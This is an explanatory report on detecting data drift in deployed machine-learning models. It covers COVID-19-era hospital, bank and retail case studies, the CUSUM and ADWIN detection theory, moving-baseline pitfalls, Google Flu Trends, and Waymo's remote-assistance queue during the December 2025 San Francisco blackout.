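An operator who needs only about a hundred labels may be able to pay for them instead of waiting. The hospital could pick five coughing patients at random each day and have a senior doctor judge whether each one needs a bed, regardless of how many beds are free. It could then place the same kind of bets against the claim that at most 15% of such patients need one. If the true share has risen to 40%, the stake typically reaches $100 after about 25 patients, or five days.

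The patients the doctor assesses have to be chosen at random. Choosing patients who come back to complain, or who already worry a nurse, would make the model look worse than it is, while choosing those who answer the telephone might make it look better. A random sample also corrects some of the distortion a crisis causes in ordinary labels, because the doctor's judgement does not depend on whether the ward is full or a test is available.

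The sample takes time from the staff in shortest supply. Five assessments a day add little work at a hospital with 200 emergency patients, but they are easy to cancel on the day they become most useful. The doctor also has to recognise who is seriously ill, which is harder with a disease she has never treated. Following up the same patients two days later would help.

A lender can't get labels as quickly, because nobody can know in a week whether a loan will be repaid. It could phone 120 new borrowers and ask whether they have lost work, or count missed first payments after a month. Both are substitutes for the real outcome, and their link to default can change, as it did for missed payments once lenders were offering payment holidays.

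### Evidence that would settle the point

A team could use the records from Zhang and colleagues' study to answer the question it left open. The team would run an input monitor, an ATC estimate and the score-vector test on the same customers, with all three set to the same false alarm rate. It would enter each piece of data on the day the company received it and compare the dates of each method's first steady alarm. It would then repeat the comparison on loans from 2020, with one set of labels as lenders recorded them at the time and another corrected for payment holidays.

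An input alarm well before March 2007 would support the view that real crises nearly always change the inputs, in which case the proof would matter little in practice. If the alarm came only after defaults had begun to rise, or the ATC estimate stayed flat throughout, lenders would have good reason to spend money on faster labels. The 2020 comparison would show how far a lender could trust its labels. If the recorded default rate fell while the corrected one rose, even a monitor with prompt labels would have shown no problem.

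Hospitals could run the cheaper test before a crisis, during an ordinary influenza season. A hospital could assess five randomly chosen patients a day and compare the resulting error rate with the one from its routine records. It would mainly measure how far the two rates diverged as the wards filled up, and whether staff kept up the daily assessments on the busiest days.

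## What production monitoring caught during the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best natural experiment so far on whether operators find out in time that a crisis is affecting their models, because it changed the data reaching hospitals, banks and shops within weeks. When a live model ran into trouble, nurses or engineers noticed because alerts multiplied or a success rate fell. Researchers ran most of the formal drift tests afterwards, on stored records. Those tests usually found that the inputs had changed, but the model had not always become worse.

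### The sepsis alerts that nurses reported

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing it in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital set the alert threshold at 6. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, head of the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, as saying that the level of alerts "felt untenable". The published accounts attribute the pause to the nurses' reports and don't mention a drift detector.

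In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They did this retrospectively, although the model had scored patients live.

| Days from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 15 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
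| 0 to 6 after | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 to 13 after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 to 20 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 to 27 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 to 41 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Part of the rise came from a drop in the number of patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. If none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, the usual 953 alerts among 6,634 people would already give a rate of 14%. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in the number of alerts.

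A simple control chart, which raises an alarm when a figure lies more than three standard deviations from its usual average, might have flagged the change before the nurses did. In the eight weeks before the first case, the weekly share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, so the chart's upper limit would have been about 10.3%. The share crossed that limit in the second week, at least a week before Michigan's pause. A single hospital's figures are noisier than those of 24 combined, so its own chart might have taken longer. The choice of test also matters, because the population stability index, calculated for patients with and without an alert, would have reached only about 0.15 by the sixth week, well below the 0.25 that counts as substantial drift.

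Neither the chart nor the nurses could show whether the alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call them spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a form of concept shift, so the hospital's AI governing committee switched the model off. But Wong and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that letter, did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that the remaining patients were sicker on average and more than a quarter of those hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Many alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger, even if the usual response, designed for bacterial infections, was wrong.

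The pause immediately reduced the burden on nurses. It also removed the warning for patients who did have bacterial sepsis, and neither publication measured any resulting harm.

### Chest X-rays in Ontario

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of a drift detector on pandemic data. The researchers used a classifier to detect 14 kinds of abnormality in 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They ran the test retrospectively, simulating a hospital that checked its data as the months passed.

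The detector used an autoencoder to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers, then appended the classifier's 14 outputs. It compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two groups of points lie. To check whether chance could explain the gap, it shuffled images between the groups many times. It reported drift if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large.

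The classifier's AUROC stayed roughly level through the first wave. The drift detector flagged the wave after a delay, and later flagged its end. Kore and colleagues write that the new pattern in the lungs and the drop in other kinds of patients were both obvious to radiologists.

The detector's design caused some of the delay. It drew older and newer groups of images from 30-day periods, with a 30-day gap between them. When patients stayed away from the hospital, the team widened the period until it held 500 images. Widening the period this way slows detection whenever a crisis reduces the number of cases.

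The steady AUROC is also less reassuring than it seems. The labels used to score the classifier were extracted by software from radiologists' reports and covered the same 14 abnormalities, which did not include COVID-19. If a COVID-19 patient's report mentioned an opaque patch in the lung, the classifier only had to detect the patch. The AUROC therefore shows that the classifier could still recognise the old abnormalities, but not whether it could distinguish COVID-19 from older diseases.

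### How many images the test needed

In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues created artificial shifts by adding extra patients of one kind to the newer group. When they added men, the test never detected the shift with 500 images, and the p-value stayed above 0.1 even for the largest shift. With 4,000 images in each group, the test reached significance only when the extra men made up 40% of the newer group. If half the patients were men before the addition, about 70% would be men after it.

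Over the five years, the hospital group produced about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, so it would have needed a month of X-rays to detect a change in its patients. Front-desk staff might have noticed the same change in a day. A small hospital could need most of a year to collect enough X-rays to detect it.

The first wave triggered the detector with only 500 images, presumably because it changed the lungs in the pictures as well as the mix of patients. Sensitivity also varied between groups in ways the team could not fully explain. At 4,000 images, a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 set off the detector, but patients over 65 required a 30% increase, which is a weakness when monitoring a disease that mainly hospitalises older people. The difference may be partly because the younger group made up only 6% of patients, so the smaller increase nearly doubled its share, while the larger one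 took the over-65s only from 62% to about 73%. However, rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because inpatients were the largest class of patient and were still easier to detect than outpatients.

### What an alarm means when accuracy has not fallen

Kore and colleagues argue that an operator who gets a drift alarm while accuracy looks normal should decide which to believe based on where the accuracy figure comes from.

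If labels arrive late, the figure describes the past, and the alarm is a reason to pay for new labels now. If staff check a sample of cases, the mix of cases in the sample may no longer match the current one. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients used to be 90% men, and the model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error is 9.2%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the real error is 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%.

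Automatic labeling software can fail for the same reason as the model, since both depend on the changed data. This problem could also have affected the Ontario study's AUROC. A drift alarm adds little to safety only when labels are prompt, complete and accurate, and in that case it mostly helps explain what has changed.

Another limit of AUROC is that it would not change if the model halved every patient's estimated risk. Kore and colleagues also tried the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, and found it little better at revealing drift. Scores for individual diseases moved more, but they were noisy, and monitoring them would mean tracking 14 separate scores.

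The sensible response to a drift alarm is to check the model on recent cases, which someone must first label. In March 2020, the radiologists qualified to label new chest X-rays were already busy reading them for patient care.

### Hospital models that got worse

Duckworth and colleagues trained a model on earlier emergency patients in Southampton, England, to predict who would need admission, then ran it on later records up to the end of April 2020. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 before the national lockdown of 23 March to 0.826 after it. Performance did not drop significantly in the first weeks of March, although the mix of patients was already changing. Fewer people were walking in, the average age was rising and a larger share needed a bed.

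Each week had too few patients to measure the drop in AUROC reliably. The AUROC for all 4,726 lockdown patients had a margin of error of about ±0.012, but one week's patients would give a margin of nearly ±0.03, about the size of the drop. Late labels were not a problem, since the hospital soon knew whom it had admitted.

Average precision, another common measure, reflects how often the model is right when it predicts admission. It rose because a larger share of patients needed admission, so an operator who watched only that number would have wrongly thought the model had improved.

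Duckworth and colleagues suggest tracking how much each input contributes to the predictions. Breathing rate became more important in March 2020, which could have served as an early sign of a respiratory epidemic. It had also become more important in December 2019, perhaps because of influenza, so an alarm based on it might have gone off then too.

A study of surgical patients in Germany shows more clearly how the choice of measure matters. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used automated software to build 269 models that predicted death in hospital after surgery. They trained the models on 102,666 operations from 2014 to 2019 and tested them on two later periods.

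| Average over the 269 models | January to March 2020 | April and May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The second measure summarises, across all thresholds, the share of patients flagged as likely to die who did die. Random guessing would score about 0.01. The model's score fell by more than two-thirds while the AUROC still looked respectable. The death rate stayed at about 1%, so a monitor of outcomes alone would have missed this decline. A test on the inputs would have helped, because the distributions of patients' ages and preoperative blood results differed significantly from the earlier data in April and May, but not in January to March.

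These results rest on only about 22 deaths among the 2,251 operations in the second period. A hospital checking each month would have had about 11 deaths, too few to be very confident in even a large decline.

The team also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving older records less weight, training only on the previous six months, and rescaling the numerical inputs, but none of these prevented the loss. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, an earlier paper on surgical patients, found that the abrupt change in the data partly receded after several months. A model hurriedly retrained on data from the first wave could therefore have needed retraining again.

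### More false positives from a model that ranked as well as before

The largest study examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration gives more than five million veterans each week, estimating their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Several of the agency's offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) retrospectively recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020. They found no significant drift up to 2018. Between the 2019 and 2020 scores, the share of high-risk veterans who went on to be hospitalised or die fell from 15.7% to 14.3%, and false positives rose by about 7,100.

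The paper's own yearly figures suggest that the algorithm had not become much worse at finding people at risk. In every year, the tenth of veterans it scored highest included between 47% and 50% of those who were later hospitalised or died. But the share of all veterans who had that outcome fell from 3.9% for the 2018 scores to 3.0% for the 2020 scores. An algorithm that always flags a tenth of the population will have more false positives when fewer people have the outcome.

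Some veterans may also have stayed away from hospital despite being ill, in which case the label changed more than their health did. The timing also leaves the pandemic's role uncertain. Precision fell most for the scores from December 2019, and most of the 90 days after those scores passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. An alarm on this measure would have correctly flagged a fall in precision, but it might have been wrong to conclude that the model needed retraining because of COVID-19.

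### A live tool that showed no drift

Amsterdam's university hospital monitored the live predictions of a clinical tool, though well after the first wave. The tool predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) ran the tool in the background from October 2021 to September 2022, hidden from the doctors, and plotted its accuracy on monthly control charts.

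The tool's training data included no COVID-19 patients, who made up 11% of the 3,035 visits. Its AUROC averaged 0.78, and none of the three accuracy measures crossed its control limits. The share of patients admitted did cross its limits, probably in part because the hospital was relaxing its COVID-19 rules. This input alarm, raised during live use, required no action.

However, the charts could have detected only a severe failure. With about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures a month, chance could shift the monthly AUROC by about 0.05. Monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. With limits at three standard deviations, a lasting fall from 0.78 to 0.70 could go unnoticed for months. The data show that the tool's performance did not collapse during the later, milder part of the pandemic, but they don't establish Schinkel and colleagues' broader conclusion that the tool is robust to changing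 conditions.

### Groceries and banks

Monitoring worked better at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company that uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. Fortune (2020) reported that a measure of how many items its shoppers could find fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March 2020. The drop alerted engineers that the model needed retraining. Instacart said its model at the time struggled to keep up with rapidly changing stock. The company changed the model and, it said, doubled how often the model ran.

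In this case, the warning came from live measurement of results rather than from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Every order produced labels within hours, because the shopper either found each item or didn't. The success rate fell from 93% to 61%, and a sample of 100 items would have been enough to show a drop that large.

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks representing about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35%, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) attributes this mainly to large economic movements, such as rising unemployment and widespread mortgage payment holidays, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models.

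The survey recorded whether the effect was large or small, but not who noticed it or how long that took. The other banks' models may also have had problems, because late labels and payment holidays could still have been hiding defaults in August. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests.

### Monitoring practice since the pandemic

Monitoring of some kind is now common in American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% evaluated or monitored models after putting them into use, and 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded. The question was new in 2024, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

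The question was also broad enough that a hospital could answer yes if it had reviewed a model once after installing it or if it tested for drift every day. The organisational change is clearer, since two-thirds of the hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. Michigan had a similar arrangement, which allowed it to reach a decision based on the nurses' complaints. Finlayson and colleagues had recommended such committees, along with an easy way for clinical staff to report problems.

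Technical practice is less settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers, with an emphasis on generative AI. It describes best practices and proven methods as "nascent" and lists drift detection among the unsolved problems. Workshop participants disagreed on how often to monitor, and one said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. Kore and colleagues had asked for guidance on the same point two years earlier. Without such a plan, a hospital would have to work out its response during the next epidemic.

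### Evidence that would settle the point

Records from the 24 hospitals in the sepsis study could supply the missing comparison. A team could replay those from November 2019 to April 2020 in the order they arrived, running a control chart of alerts, a test on the inputs and a check of accuracy as each diagnosis came in. The team would set every threshold on earlier winters, allowing perhaps one false alarm a season. It would then compare the date of each alarm with that of the first complaint from a nurse, as recorded in emails and committee minutes. Doctors would review a random sample of alerts to see how many were right.

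If the charts at most of the hospitals gave a week's warning, every hospital should have one, since it costs almost nothing. If nurses usually complained first, the money would be better spent making their reports quick and easy to act on. The doctors' review would show whether Michigan switched off a broken model or an accurate one whose alerts its staff no longer had time to answer.

Replayed records can't show how people would respond to an alarm. To test this, a hospital could feed altered data into its monitor without warning the staff, once on a quiet day and once in the worst week of an influenza season, and compare how long somebody took to act. If the response took twice as long in the busy week, the hospital couldn't rely on even a prompt alarm in an epidemic, because staff would act on it too late.

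## How fast drift detectors can raise an alarm, and how slow crises escape them

The pandemic changed hospital records within weeks, so even a simple control chart might have detected the change quickly. Other crises build over months, as when borrowers fall behind on their loans or a resistant infection spreads from ward to ward. A drift detector can find a very small change given enough time, and statisticians have worked out how long the best possible detector needs. Operators lose some of that sensitivity when they raise thresholds to limit false alarms, and they can lose much more if they update the baseline during a slow crisis.

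### Adding up small pieces of evidence

Suppose the hospital counts its coughing patients each day. It usually has 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, and it wants to notice a rise of half a standard deviation, or about two extra patients a day. No single day's count could show that. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) therefore carries evidence over from one day to the next:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

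Here $x_n$ is the count on day *n*, $f_0$ gives its probability in normal times, and $f_1$ its probability after the rise. The logarithm is positive when the count is more probable after the rise than in normal times, and negative when it is less probable. For this hospital, the logarithm equals half the number of standard deviations above average, minus 0.125. A day with 26 coughs adds 0.58, and a day with 17 subtracts 0.48. The sum can't go below zero, so a quiet month doesn't create a deficit that a later rise would have to overcome.

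The test raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 6.6, it gives a false alarm about once in 10,000 days and takes 49 days, on average, to detect the two extra patients. If the count jumped to 60 a day, the test would raise an alarm by the second day.

CUSUM needs a guess at what the new data will look like. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) only compares older data with newer data. The difficulty for any such method is how far back to look. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of detectors, notes that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. ADWIN lets the window grow until it finds a change. It tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$, and it declares drift if the two averages differ by more than

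$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}$$

where *n* is the total number of values and *δ* sets the tolerance for false alarms. It then discards the older part and starts growing again.

Suppose ADWIN monitors whether each of the triage model's predictions was wrong, with *δ* at 0.002 and 2,000 earlier patients in the window. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30%, ADWIN can raise an alarm after about 210 new patients, which takes little more than a day, plus the wait for labels. If the rate rises only to 12%, ADWIN needs nearly eight months of patients on each side of the change. Versions that account for the data's variance need fewer patients.

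### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden asked how quickly any detector could react if the change came at the worst possible moment. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work, describes how he limited false alarms by fixing the average time between them, *G*, and then looked for the smallest worst-case delay. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the classical answer:

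$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln G}{D}$$

*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new data and the old, measures how much evidence of the change each new observation adds on average, and $\ln G$ is roughly the total needed before an alarm is safe. CUSUM achieves a delay of about $(\ln G)/D$ observations when *G* is very large. For data that follow a bell curve whose average moves by *s* standard deviations, *D* is $s^2/2$, so a shift one-fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect.

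The formula is a first approximation and is too pessimistic for small shifts. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis, 2014) gives exact expressions for a signal observed continuously. The table shows results from both the formula and the exact expressions for *G* = 10,000.

| Shift in standard deviations | *D* | Observations by the simple formula | Observations by the exact expressions |
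|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 | 605 |

For separate observations, such as daily counts, a standard approximation in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) leads to the same last column. The simple formula overshoots because CUSUM's sum barely changes from one observation to the next when each carries little evidence, so 10,000 observations contain far fewer than 10,000 separate chances of a false alarm.

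The delay depends on the logarithm of *G*, so accepting many more false alarms shortens it only moderately. If the hospital accepted one false alarm a year instead of one in 27 years, it would detect the two extra patients in 24 days instead of 49. Sampling more often can save much more time. Xie and colleagues point out that a delay of 60 observations is two months for daily samples but one second for a sensor that takes 60 samples a second.

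These figures are for a detector tuned in advance to the size of the shift, so they are optimistic for a new kind of crisis. If a concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, *D* is zero for an input monitor and the delay is infinite.

### A thousand monitors

A hospital group with 40 models and 25 input fields for each has 1,000 streams to monitor. If each stream's monitor gives one false alarm per 10,000 checks, the group gets one every ten rounds of checks, or about 880 a year if the checks are hourly. Spending half an hour on each would take roughly a quarter of one analyst's working time. If a real shift came twice a year and set off one monitor each time, only about one alarm in 440 would be real, and the analyst would probably start closing alarms without reading them.

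Setting each monitor to one false alarm per ten million hours would cut the group's total to one per 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The delay in detecting a shift of half a standard deviation would then rise from 49 checks to 104, and for a tenth of a standard deviation from 605 to about 1,960. The added delay seems reasonable for sudden crises but large for slow ones.

Another approach is to limit the share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, warns that this can cause long delays when a change comes late, because the alarm threshold has risen by then. A system that had run for years before its first crisis would therefore be slow to react to it.

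False alarms still average one per ten checks when the monitors are correlated, but they arrive in bunches. A cold weekend might set off 30 monitors at once and look like the start of an epidemic.

Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis proved that when a change may begin in any one of several data streams, running a separate CUSUM on each and acting on the first alarm is close to the best possible method if false alarms are rare. An operator who expects the same change in every stream can detect it sooner by pooling the data. Suppose 100 hospitals each see a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, and their ordinary fluctuations are independent. The average across hospitals rises by one of its own standard deviations, so CUSUM detects the change in 15 days instead of 605. But weather and school holidays affect many hospitals together, and a correlation of just 0.1 between hospitals would lengthen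 the delay to about 112 days, which is still more than a year shorter than without pooling.

### When the baseline follows the crisis

All these delays assume a fixed baseline. Many operators use a moving average instead, which shifts each day by a fraction *a* of the gap between the new value and the old baseline. If the true level rises by *r* a day, the gap $g_t$ between day *t*'s value and the previous baseline follows

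$$g_{t+1} = (1-a)\,g_t + r$$

and settles at $r/a$, where the baseline rises as fast as the data. Suppose *a* is 1/30, the level rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day, and an alarm sounds when the gap reaches 3. The table ignores day-to-day noise.

| Day | Rise since the start (gap from a fixed baseline) | Gap from the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 3.0 (alarm) | 1.30 |
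| 120 | 6.0 | 1.47 |

The moving baseline never triggers an alarm, because the gap can't exceed 1.5. In the hospital, this rise adds one coughing patient to the daily count every five days. By day 120 the count is about 45 instead of 20, and the monitor rates that as nearly normal.

Real counts are noisy, so with a gap of 1.5, the count would exceed the limit on about one day in 15. Staff could easily dismiss an occasional alarm that was gone by the next morning.

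A detector that uses a moving average as its baseline can miss a steady rise altogether, but the average can't keep up indefinitely with exponential growth, which is common in epidemics. If the number of extra patients doubles every 30 days, the alarm sounds about 38 days later than it would with a fixed baseline, by which time there are 2.4 times as many extra patients.

Even with the moving baseline, the CUSUM described earlier would raise an alarm after about five weeks if applied to the daily gaps, because a gap of 1.5 that persists for weeks is strong evidence of drift. But the test treats gaps below 0.25 as normal, so it would usually miss a rise of 0.008 standard deviations a day, even though the level would move by about three standard deviations within a year.

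### Why operators update baselines, and how to limit the damage

Operators update a drift detector's baseline partly to avoid repeated alarms about harmless changes, such as influenza each winter or the opening of a new clinic. They also update it when engineers retrain the model. Retraining changes the model's confidence scores even if the patients stay the same, so the old scores are no longer a valid comparison.

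One remedy is to compare new data with both a fixed and a moving baseline. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor for attacks on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys with pulses of light. It compares the newest data with measurements from when the equipment was set up and, separately, with the previous 48 time windows. The moving comparison cancels slow, harmless drift and shows sudden attacks clearly. An attacker who increases the disturbance slowly enough can evade it, but the fixed comparison eventually detects the attack. A hospital could similarly compare its current patients with last month's and with those from the same month in earlier years, which would also allow for seasonal influenza. Someone would need to decide whether each lasting change from earlier years is harmless, because otherwise the alarm would stay on.

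The hospital could force that decision by limiting the baseline's cumulative change. Once the baseline had moved by two standard deviations, a named person would have to approve any further movement. In the worked example, the baseline would reach this limit on about day 66, only six days after a detector with a fixed baseline would have raised an alarm.

The hospital should also log each reset, with the date, the size of the change and the reason. Otherwise six managers could each approve a rise of one standard deviation, all for sensible reasons, without anyone noticing that the total was six standard deviations. The hospital should log retraining too, because a model's new training data often becomes the new baseline.

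### Recent tests on gradual drift

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared ways of deciding when to retrain a model that otherwise stays frozen. In simulated streams of 10,000 cases, the right answers changed halfway through, either all at once or gradually over 1,000 cases. Each method could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows accuracy after the change began.

| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change |
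|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| When ADWIN detects drift | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% |

ADWIN used only 30% of its allowance under gradual change, and a rough calculation suggests that the change within its window was too small to trigger it more often. The frozen model's error rate rose by about 26 percentage points over 1,000 cases, so the two halves of Dasari's 500-case window would differ by only six or seven points. At his setting, the simple form of ADWIN's bound requires a difference of more than 23 points.

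The error threshold had the opposite problem and used most of its allowed retrainings on noise before the change came. ADWIN did the same on a dataset of card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. In 51 of 54 configurations, it used all its retrainings on false alarms before the drift began.

*AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts demand for cloud computing, also found that classical detectors performed poorly. Using ADWIN or either of two others was no better than never adapting the model, whether the drift was sudden or gradual, but updating it every eight steps reduced the error. The paper introduced its own detector, tuned to the task, so the older ones may not have had their best settings.

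These results support retraining on a schedule, at least when labels arrive immediately, as they did in Dasari's tests. But scheduled retraining gives no warning, so the model may recover without anyone learning that conditions have changed.

A monitor can also miss a change when the model updates itself continuously. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) ran a CUSUM-type test on the errors of an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from each new label. The test caught none of 1,080 shifts in simulated financial data. It caught 932 when the model was a single simple tree that adapted more slowly. The forest corrected itself so quickly that its errors stopped before the test's running sum reached the threshold.

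Larger changes could be harder to detect than moderate ones. In another of the team's experiments, the test caught 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50, because the forest adapted faster to the bigger change. ADWIN, which doesn't need errors to keep accumulating, caught 1,063 of the 1,080 shifts in the financial data, but it did badly on some real data where the model already made many mistakes.

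Freezing the forest's structure and switching off its internal detectors restored most of the CUSUM-type test's alarms, but it lowered accuracy by about 24 points after the most severe change. An operator could probably avoid that loss by using the adaptive model for decisions and running a frozen copy alongside it only for monitoring. The copy's errors would keep accumulating and show how much conditions had changed since it was frozen.

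### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how long an error can persist in public view. The service used search queries to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its official figures. Its first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual flu season, and engineers then updated the model. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The problem became widely known only in early 2013, when *Nature* reported that the service's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

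*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up on the 2013–14 season, attributes the errors at least partly to changes in Google's own search engine and to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports in the model. Catching the errors hardly required better detection theory, since the official figures needed to check the estimates arrived only about two weeks late. If someone had simply recorded each week whether the estimate was too high or too low, and had accepted one false alarm in ten years, the classical formula gives a delay of about 15 weeks for an error this one-sided. This assumes that good estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. The alarm would have come around the end of 2011, more than a year before the report in *Nature*.

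That date is optimistic, because an error in one week made a similar error more likely the next, and such runs call for a higher threshold, which delays the alarm. Even if the delay had been twice as long, the problem would have been exposed in the spring of 2012. The useful safeguard for a service like this one would have been a routine comparison with the official count and a person responsible for acting on it.

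### Evidence that would settle the point

The best evidence would come from replaying past slow crises, such as the decline in American mortgage lending before 2008 or the spread of a drug-resistant infection through a region's hospitals. A team would run a one-day threshold, CUSUM and ADWIN, each with a fixed and a moving baseline. It would tune every combination to produce the same total number of false alarms on earlier, calmer years, then feed in each record on the day it became available. The main result would be how many weeks before or after the first public warning from an expert each combination raised an alarm.

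If CUSUM with a moving baseline usually raised the alarm first, operators could keep updating their baselines and switch to CUSUM. If only fixed baselines gave a useful warning, adding a comparison with a fixed baseline would be worth the extra alarms. If no combination of test and baseline caught slow crises at a false-alarm rate that staff could handle, the money would be better spent on pooling data between institutions.

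Companies and hospitals could also use their existing records to reconstruct every baseline update and retraining of the past five years and add up how far each model's baseline has moved. A large total with no sign that anyone reviewed it would show that the moving-baseline problem exists in practice, whatever the results of the replays.

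## What happens when many systems defer to humans at once

An early warning helps only if somebody is free to act on it. In the San Francisco blackout, requests from Waymo's driverless taxis overwhelmed the people answering them. Researchers have designed rules that account for how busy the staff are before sending them another case. These rules protect the staff by leaving more decisions to the model, which is a bad tradeoff if the model has just become unreliable. Applying one human decision to many requests looks more promising, provided the requests really are alike.

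### The blackout of 20 December 2025

After a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, Waymo (2026) filed a report with the California Public Utilities Commission describing how its cars coped. The cars sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross an intersection where the traffic lights are out. Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, recalled writing earlier that year that he did not know what the cars did while they waited. According to the filing, they stay where they are until an assistant replies.

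*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and draws on the records of 911 dispatchers, firefighters and transit staff.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
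| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 pm | 911 dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote assistants rise far above normal, and replies slow down | Waymo |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of problem cars reach the city in the largest numbers | SFMTA |

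Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that first responders moved. It also counts the stops as more than 1,500 separate cars, which can't be right because only 829 were in the area.

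Waymo attributes some of the stops to traffic jams, erratic drivers and routine delays such as a crowded merge, rather than to dark signals. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there were more than four successful crossings for each long stop. The cars could mostly handle the intersections, but they all depended on the same queue for confirmation, which failed.

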